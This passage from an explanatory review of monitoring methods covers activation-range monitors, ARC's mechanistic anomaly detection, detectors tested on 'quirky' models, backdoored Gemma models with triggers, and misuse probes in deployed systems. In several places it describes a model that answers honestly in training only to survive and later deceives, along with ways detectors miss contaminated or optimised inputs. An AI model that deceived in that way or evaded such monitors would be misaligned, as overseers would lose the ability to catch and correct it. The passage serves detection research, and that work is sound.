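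Henzinger and colleagues prove two similar statements about boxes. The first is that the monitor never rejects an input used to build it. For an auditor, this is both a strength and a weakness. If someone planted a hidden behaviour by adding examples of it to the training data, and the monitor's builder used the same data and labels, the monitor would accept those examples as normal.

The second statement is closer to what an auditor wants. If the monitor rejects an answer, the input does not belong to the predicted class. This holds only if the boxes have converged, meaning that no further input of a known class could enlarge them. The list must therefore already be complete for ordinary inputs, and no finite amount of training data establishes that. Even then, an unfamiliar object can produce values inside a box.

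A monitor can support a stronger claim if a verifier has checked everything on its list. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe combining a monitor with a verifier for networks that are too large to verify from the input onwards. The auditor records the range of values each unit takes at a late layer and proves that no combination of values within those ranges leads to an unsafe output. At run time, the monitor checks that the values are within the ranges.

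In the six-unit network, suppose that in training units 1 and 2 always output between 1 and 3, and unit 3 always outputs zero. The second layer turns any values in these ranges into an answer of at most $-1$. If a monitor on the first layer warns whenever a value falls outside its range, every answer without a warning is at most $-1$, whatever the input. The system's availability is now uncertain instead of its safety, because nobody knows in advance how often the monitor will interrupt.

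An incomplete list of regions could work in the same way. The auditor would check each listed region with a linear program and treat every input outside the list as unsafe. This requires whole patterns and $g = 0$, because enlarging the list would admit unchecked regions. It is therefore practical only for networks small enough that most inputs fall in listed regions.

### Comparison with other detectors

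Most comparisons of monitors test whether they can detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that detecting the network's mistakes is a different task. A network may handle an unusual picture correctly and fail on an ordinary one. A monitor of internal states cannot distinguish a strange pattern caused by an unusual input from one caused by the network misreading an ordinary input.

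In *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022) call the 2018 monitor too inefficient for modern networks and replace its BDD with a brute-force search. They keep every training pattern in a graphics processor's memory and compute the Hamming distance from the new pattern to each. The monitor gives a warning if the nearest one is too far away. For convolutional layers, which apply the same filters all over an image, they take each filter's highest output and count it as on or off. The decision to warn combines results from several layers.

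They tested this on two large image classifiers in 308 combinations of datasets. On the classifier VGG-16, their monitor had on average a 91.4% chance of ranking a random unusual image as stranger than a random normal one. The best rival, at 88.4%, used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far activations lie from their training average while allowing for units that vary together. On the second classifier, ResNet-50, the monitor beat its best rival by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The monitor took 8 to 15 milliseconds per image, compared with 86 to 217 for the Mahalanobis method. On some datasets, a rival did clearly better. When CIFAR-10's small photographs were the normal images for VGG-16, the monitor scored 83.6% and a detector called ODIN scored 91.5%.

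Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) argue in *Neuron Activation Coverage* that reducing each unit to on or off throws away useful information. They multiply a unit's output by a measure of its influence on the network's answer, and record how often each resulting value occurred in training. They treat an input as suspicious if it gives many units values that were rare in training. Olber and colleagues had argued that on/off states should be enough, because a unit that is off for a training example learns nothing from it. The two studies used different networks and test images, so their scores do not show whether on/off states are enough.

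These ranking scores are a poor guide to how a monitor would perform in service, where false alarms must be rare. In *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026), a measure of the network's uncertainty had an 83.6% chance of ranking a picture of a house number as stranger than a normal image, but it detected only 2.8% of the house numbers when the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal images.

Their own monitor checks eight summary numbers against their ranges, including the image's average brightness, the share of first-layer units that are off, and the network's confidence. The table compares its results with those of Liu and colleagues, who set their threshold to catch 95% of unusual images and measured the false alarms.

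| Detector | Normal images | Normal images flagged | Unusual images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 18.3% | 95% |
| Nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 24.3% | 95% |
| Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 40.1% | 95% |
| ViM | CIFAR-100 | 50.7% | 95% |
| Sateesan and Dushku | CIFAR-10 | 1.03% | 13.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 4.9% |

The first four rows are averages over four collections of unusual images, and the last two cover house numbers only. In each pair, the monitor based on unit values or ranges did better than the other. None of the six could catch most unusual images without flagging more than a few normal ones. Some failures also don't show in the averages. With CIFAR-100 as the normal images and photographs of places as the unusual ones, the method of Liu and colleagues flagged 73.6% of normal images, while another detector needed to flag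 only 53.6%.

No monitor is best at detecting every kind of unusual input. In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) scored 19 monitors on a small MNIST network. The monitor that was best at detecting random noise scored 89% on that task but 0% on digits with inverted colours, so it ranked practically every inverted image as more normal than the ordinary ones. They left the box monitor out of this comparison because it has no single threshold to vary. Monitizer's collection does not include the 2018 on/off monitor.

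Enlarging a list of patterns can also make it too broad. Sateesan and Dushku first tried summarising each input as a 24-bit code and accepting any code close to one of five typical ones. To keep false alarms low, they had to accept codes within a Hamming distance of 10. Each typical code then covered 27.1% of all possible codes, and no smaller distance usefully separated normal from abnormal inputs.

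### Tests closer to real use

Range monitors do better when a fault persists. Sateesan and Dushku built a monitor into a circuit that takes at most two clock cycles to decide whether to flag an input. They tested it on a network after flipping random bits in its stored weights. Of the 18 corrupted versions with ordinary 32-bit weights, ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged 66.5% to 100% of their inputs. The other eight were as accurate as before, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of their inputs.

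In such cases, a system can combine warnings over time. If it raises an alarm only when four of the last six inputs were flagged, a healthy network should cause a false alarm about once in 9.2 million inputs, or once in 11 days at 10 inputs a second. The weakest of the harmful faults would still cause an alarm within 12 inputs 94% of the time. These figures assume that warnings on successive inputs are independent, which is doubtful for video. This rule also cannot raise an alarm for a single unusual input. Of the altered images that fooled the network, the monitor flagged 16.1% for one kind of attack and 1.3% for another, even though neither attacker was trying to evade it.

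Dario and colleagues, including researchers from the aerospace company Thales and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tested a box monitor on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They cite the European aviation regulator, EASA, among the authorities that stress the need to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The network made a mistake on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of runways it had not seen in training.

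| Monitors | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Box monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Box monitor and two checks on the inputs | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

All figures are shares of the full set of images. The box monitor caught a fifth of the mistakes. One of the two additional checks compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. The other compares simple properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. Together, the three caught nearly half of the mistakes but also rejected almost two fifths of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the resulting availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

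The box monitor was least useful when the network made the most mistakes. With heavy random noise added to the images, the network got 81.6% of them wrong, and the monitor rejected only about one in 17 of those mistakes. The check on brightness and other simple image properties rejected all of them.

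## Detecting unusual computation in language models

A monitor that compares a language model's internal states with those seen in training would warn constantly, because almost every state is new. A more useful monitor would warn only when the model reaches its answer in a new way.

Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, posed this problem in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, means getting a model to report information it has but leaves out of its output.) Suppose a diamond sits in a vault, several cameras film it, and an AI model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. Usually the model predicts pictures of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it might also do so because a robber will swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same in all these cases, so no one can distinguish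 the cases by looking only at the output.

Christiano assumes that the owner has a trusted set, a collection of situations in which the diamond appears safe only because it is safe. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of determining whether the model's output on a new input arises for the same reasons as on the trusted set. Let $f(x)$ be a number that describes the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, the detector must determine how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from whatever makes $f$ vary on the trusted set. Whether $x^*$ passes this test depends on how the model handles it, regardless of how strange or ordinary it looks.

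An auditor who takes this approach needs to describe only the normal mechanisms, which are the ones that the trusted inputs use. The detector should flag any other mechanism, so the auditor does not have to list it in advance. Even a perfect detector would support a weaker claim than a complete list, because it could show only that a model never does something unnoticed, not that the model never does it.

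### Explanations that nobody has to read

ARC wanted to describe normal behaviour by explaining, from the model's weights, why the model's outputs on trusted inputs follow the pattern they do. Nobody expects to prove that a learned simulation of physics keeps diamonds in place, so ARC looks for heuristic explanations instead of proofs. These explanations may assume that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them.

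ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the model's structure indicates that the conditions are independent, the estimated chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Random testing would need about $10^{18}$ samples to find one, but measuring the three conditions separately takes only about three million. If the conditions are dependent, the estimate may be far too low, and the explanation has to include that dependence.

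Such an explanation would be written in a formal language for another program to use. It could be as large as the network and as unreadable to a person, so the method would not require anyone to understand a large model.

Christiano hoped that detecting unusual computation would expose a model that answers honestly in training only to survive, then gives false answers in deployment. The same parts of the network might be active in both cases, but the answers would vary with the model's beliefs about the world in training and with its strategy in deployment. A detector that could trace this variation to its source would flag the first false answer, and the developers could shut the model down and retrain it.

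Detecting unusual computation in language models remains a hope in 2026. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer (2026) lists five ingredients of ARC's plan and marks only mechanistic anomaly detection as optional. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

ARC now works mainly on estimating a network's average output from its weights, at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. For multilayer networks with random weights, it has an algorithm that does better than sampling. An estimator for trained networks must also account for structure that random networks lack. Winer says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this problem.

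Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than even odds. Detecting anomalies in ARC's sense would require both assumptions to be true.

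### Measuring distance from normal activations

Other researchers have run experiments without a definition of a "reason". *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* presents such experiments as a complement to ARC's theory. In most of them, researchers assume that an unusual mechanism will produce unusual activations, and use standard statistics to look for outliers.

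The simplest detector of this kind runs the model on the trusted inputs and records the activation vector at one layer, for example at the last token of each prompt. It then computes the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The score of a new activation $h$ is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

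$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}.$$

Suppose the layer has only two units, and four trusted inputs give the activations (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6). The mean is (5, 5). Each unit has a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 4, so

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d(h)^2 = \frac{5a^2 - 8ab + 5b^2}{9},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts by which the two units differ from their means. A new input with the activation (7, 7) has $a = b = 2$ and a distance of 0.94. Another with the activation (7, 3) has $a = 2$ and $b = -2$ and a distance of 2.83. Both points are equally far from the mean on an ordinary ruler. The second scores three times as high because the two units normally rise and fall together, and here they moved in opposite directions. A monitor that stored on/off states or ranges would accept both points, since both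 units are on and every value lies between 2 and 8.

The auditor then has to choose a threshold. This is usually done by scoring trusted inputs that were not used to fit $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and picking the distance that only a chosen share of them exceed. If normal activations follow a bell curve with this mean and covariance, 5% of them lie beyond a distance of 2.45 and 1% beyond 3.03. The point (7, 3) would trigger a warning at a false-alarm rate of 5% but not at 1%.

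In a real language model, $h$ has thousands of entries. With 4,000 entries, $\Sigma$ contains about 8 million different numbers and can be inverted only if there are more than 4,000 trusted examples. With fewer examples, the auditor can restrict the calculation to the directions in which the trusted data vary. The detector also treats normal behaviour as a single cloud around one mean. If the model has several normal mechanisms, their activations may form separate clouds, and a point in the empty space between them could get a low score. The local outlier factor, another common score, avoids this by comparing the density of the data around the new point with the density around its nearest neighbours.

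### Alice and Bob

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many such detectors on models that had learned two ways of answering the same questions. The models were supposed to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and, when it mentioned Bob, to use a faulty rule of thumb that sometimes also gives the right answer. The detectors were given only Alice's prompts in advance and had to recognise Bob's.

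EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, published the first version of this experiment in December 2023. A simple detector had, on average, a 95% chance of ranking a random Bob prompt as stranger than a random Alice prompt, but it could have done so just by noticing the name. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted set consisted of the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with twelve other names for each character, so the detectors had to accept hard questions and new names as normal while still flagging Bob's way of answering.

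Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, cities, science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one statement follows from another. The table gives the detectors' ranking scores, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
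| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether a statement follows | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

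On the five arithmetic tasks, the average score was about 0.9 for both models. On the other five, it was 0.69 for Mistral and 0.50 for Llama, which is chance level. The "best" columns show the detector that scored highest, chosen after the results were known, so an auditor who had to choose one in advance should expect a lower score.

The detectors scored low on Llama for the test questions about hemispheres, science and whether one statement follows from another because Llama had not learned to answer these differently for Bob, so there was no anomaly to find. But it had learned to do so for questions about populations and sentiment, and the detectors still failed on those.

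Johnston and colleagues found two factors that mostly account for the pattern. One is how strongly a model's answers depend on the character, which they call its quirkiness. Llama's low scores generally went with low quirkiness, although sentiment was hard to detect even where quirkiness was high. The other is how far apart the two characters' activations lie, relative to their overall spread:

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\text{total variance of all activations}}.$$

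No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were an exception, probably because more than 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". $S$ describes the failures better than it explains them, since an auditor cannot compute it without examples of the anomaly.

A high score does not always mean that a detector has detected a different mechanism. On modular addition, Mistral showed little quirkiness, yet the detectors separated the two characters well. They may have been responding to the type of name in the prompt and not to how the model computed its answer. However, the detectors did about as well on questions where both characters give the same answer, which counts in their favour. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 where the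 answers differ, so it was not simply responding to wrong answers.

The team also tried inputs other than plain activations. One was attribution, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if each attention head gave its average output instead of its actual one. This comes closer to Christiano's question because it measures which parts of the model produced the answer. A variant called probe shift measures the effect of such changes on a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

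| What the detector reads | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Attribution | local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Probe shift | local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | number never active on trusted data | not reported | 0.74 |

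Attribution did as well as plain activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. It picked up a weak signal in some cases where activations gave none, but simply combining the two did not improve the results. Detectors based on activations mostly failed on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the sparse autoencoder method. Running several of these detectors together would therefore add little protection.

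Detectors did better when they could also analyze the unlabelled test prompts as a batch. The best of these scored 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Such a detector benefits from many examples of the same anomaly, which it gets here because Bob uses a single strategy, but it would not help against a failure that happens only once. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where the stakes are low, and that high-stakes use would need better detectors and more realistic tests.

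### Backdoored models

Christiano suggested backdoors as a test case. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, and then does what the person who planted the backdoor intended. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know which inputs activate it, so they can easily tell whether a detector works.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained versions of the language model Gemma 2B to respond with a fixed hostile sentence when triggered. When the trigger was a short tag in the prompt, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.78 after the model was trained on 1,024 examples and 0.94 after 4,096. In another version, the trigger was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The detector then scored 0.55, barely above chance, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

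Keenan and colleagues propose a detector that does not look at activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how well each altered model still predicts the original answers. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages one answer should damage the other as well. The score of a new input $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_{w}\big(\ell_i(w),\, \ell_x(w)\big),$$

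where $\ell_i(w)$ is the error on trusted example $i$ with the altered weights $w$, and $\ell_x(w)$ is the error in reproducing the answer that the unaltered model gave to $x$. A low score means that no trusted example accounts for the new answer. This detector scored 0.98 on the biography trigger and at least 0.99 on the tag, and did nearly as well on Llama 3.1 8B.

These results are a large improvement, but the test is easier than the one Christiano posed. Every triggered answer was the same hostile sentence, and no trusted answer resembled it, so anyone reading the output could have caught it. Keenan and colleagues also report that their method separates the two characters in quirky models, where the answers look alike. That evidence is more relevant to an auditor.

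For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 is the maximum. Their best detector for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best earlier method averaged 0.83. They set each threshold to the value that gave the highest rating, which requires already having examples of the attack. Their method also needs many runs of the model and gradient calculations, whereas a Mahalanobis detector needs a single run. They suggest first using a detector that needs less computation, then using theirs to check the inputs it flags.

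### Probes in deployed systems

The detectors that AI companies actually use on large models work differently. An activation probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples of what it should find. The simplest is linear. It multiplies the activation $h$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

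A probe adds little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, probes are now deployed in the safety systems around frontier models. Anthropic uses one to detect requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google DeepMind uses one to detect cyberattacks. In both designs, a probe screens everything and a language model examines what the probe flags.

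*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's system. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe also tended to make different mistakes from the separate classifiers, so the combination is stronger than either alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that the main problem was a change in the kind of input, as probes trained on short texts did not generalize to long ones.

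Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe reads the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI, and updates its score at every token. They trained it on about a million labelled passages, roughly 234,000 of them harmful, and set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set.

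At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in new sessions and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the same test. It also flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source, and 5.73% of single harmless questions about cybersecurity, where legitimate and criminal requests look most alike. A stricter threshold reduced these false alarms to 0.09% of the coding sessions and 2.0% of the cybersecurity questions, but it also reduced the share of harmful single requests caught from 78.7% to 67.6%.

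Even a false-positive rate of 0.56% produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful and the probe catches 90% of them. In a million sessions, it would flag 90 harmful ones and about 5,600 harmless ones. This is why companies have a second system check the warnings before anyone acts on them.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks that an automated red-teaming program had recorded against Beam. When they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it before the end of the response, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacks dated from before the probe was in place, so they had not been optimised to evade it. Detectors of any kind can fail against models or inputs optimised to evade them.

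Probes succeed where the quirky-model detectors failed largely because probes are trained on examples of what they should detect. This works for misuse, since developers can write or collect as many harmful requests as they need. But mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch failures that nobody has an example of, and a trained probe's accuracy is not evidence that it would detect one.

### Unusual but harmless

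The most obvious objection, which Christiano raised in the original proposal, is that a detector will also flag good behaviour if it is new. For example, a diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, the defence and the tampering are equally new, and a good detector will flag both. A reader's comment on Christiano's post argued that, in important cases, we typically want an AI to act for unusual reasons.

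The quirky models show a mild form of the problem. When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population task, Bob's prompts differed from Alice's along the direction of greatest variation. But Alice's hard questions also differed from her easy ones along the direction of second-greatest variation. A detector that scores prompts by their distance from the easy questions will therefore give the hard ones higher scores, even though the model is answering them properly.

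Christiano replies that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still find solutions that no person would think of. He adds that, for catching deception, it may be enough to flag every unusual case and have people or other systems examine it. This works only if such cases are rare enough to examine and a short delay does no harm.

The most ambitious reply uses several sensors. Suppose the diamond also rests on a pressure plate. If a clever defence keeps the diamond in place, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. A thief has to fool each sensor separately. A detector could therefore accept a new cause of normal readings as long as its effects reach both sensors through the diamond. But an honest defender may also need to protect each sensor separately from a thief who attacks both, and its actions could then look much like tampering. Christiano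 had mostly set this idea aside until ARC knew what form its explanations would take.

### When the trusted data are not clean

The second objection is that a harmful mechanism may already be active on the trusted inputs, and the detector would then learn to treat it as normal. Christiano responds by assuming that some contamination exists and putting a limit $\varepsilon$ on it. Suppose an explanation attributes the diamond's safe appearance on trusted data to four causes.

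| Cause | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| A guard stops the thief | 9.5% |
| The thief's drill breaks | 0.4% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.1% |

The auditor does not know which causes are bad, but is confident that they account for less than 1% of cases. Any set of causes that covers at least 99% of cases could therefore be the complete set of good ones. The detector accepts a new case only if every such set explains it. It rejects tampering because the other three causes cover 99.9% of cases, and accepts the guard because no set can reach 99% without it. It also rejects the broken drill, which is harmless, because the rule raises a false alarm for every rare good cause.

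The rule needs an explanation that divides the model's behaviour into causes, which nobody can yet produce for a large model. A Mahalanobis detector has no comparable protection. Suppose a share $p$ of the trusted inputs use a harmful mechanism that moves the activations a distance $s$ in one direction. These inputs pull the mean towards themselves by $ps$ and add $p(1-p)s^2$ to the variance in that direction. However large $s$ is, their average distance from the mean in that direction can be at most

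$$\frac{(1-p)\,s}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;s} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

For $p = 5\%$, the limit is about 4.4, which would still stand out in the two-unit example. But with 4,000 entries, the squared distance of an ordinary input is around 4,000 and typically varies by about 90, while the harmful mechanism adds at most 19. The method of Keenan and colleagues was more robust. They report that its accuracy declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

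Both answers assume that the harmful mechanism is rare in the trusted set. A model that behaves well only because good behaviour currently serves its own aims would be using that mechanism on every trusted input. When it later turns against its users, one could say that it is acting for its usual reason. Christiano replies that the source of variation has changed from the model's beliefs to its strategy. That difference is real, but a detector needs a narrow description of normal behaviour to notice it, and such a description will also exclude many harmless responses to new situations. Until someone defines what counts as the same reason, nobody can say whether any description would catch the change in strategy without also flagging those harmless responses.
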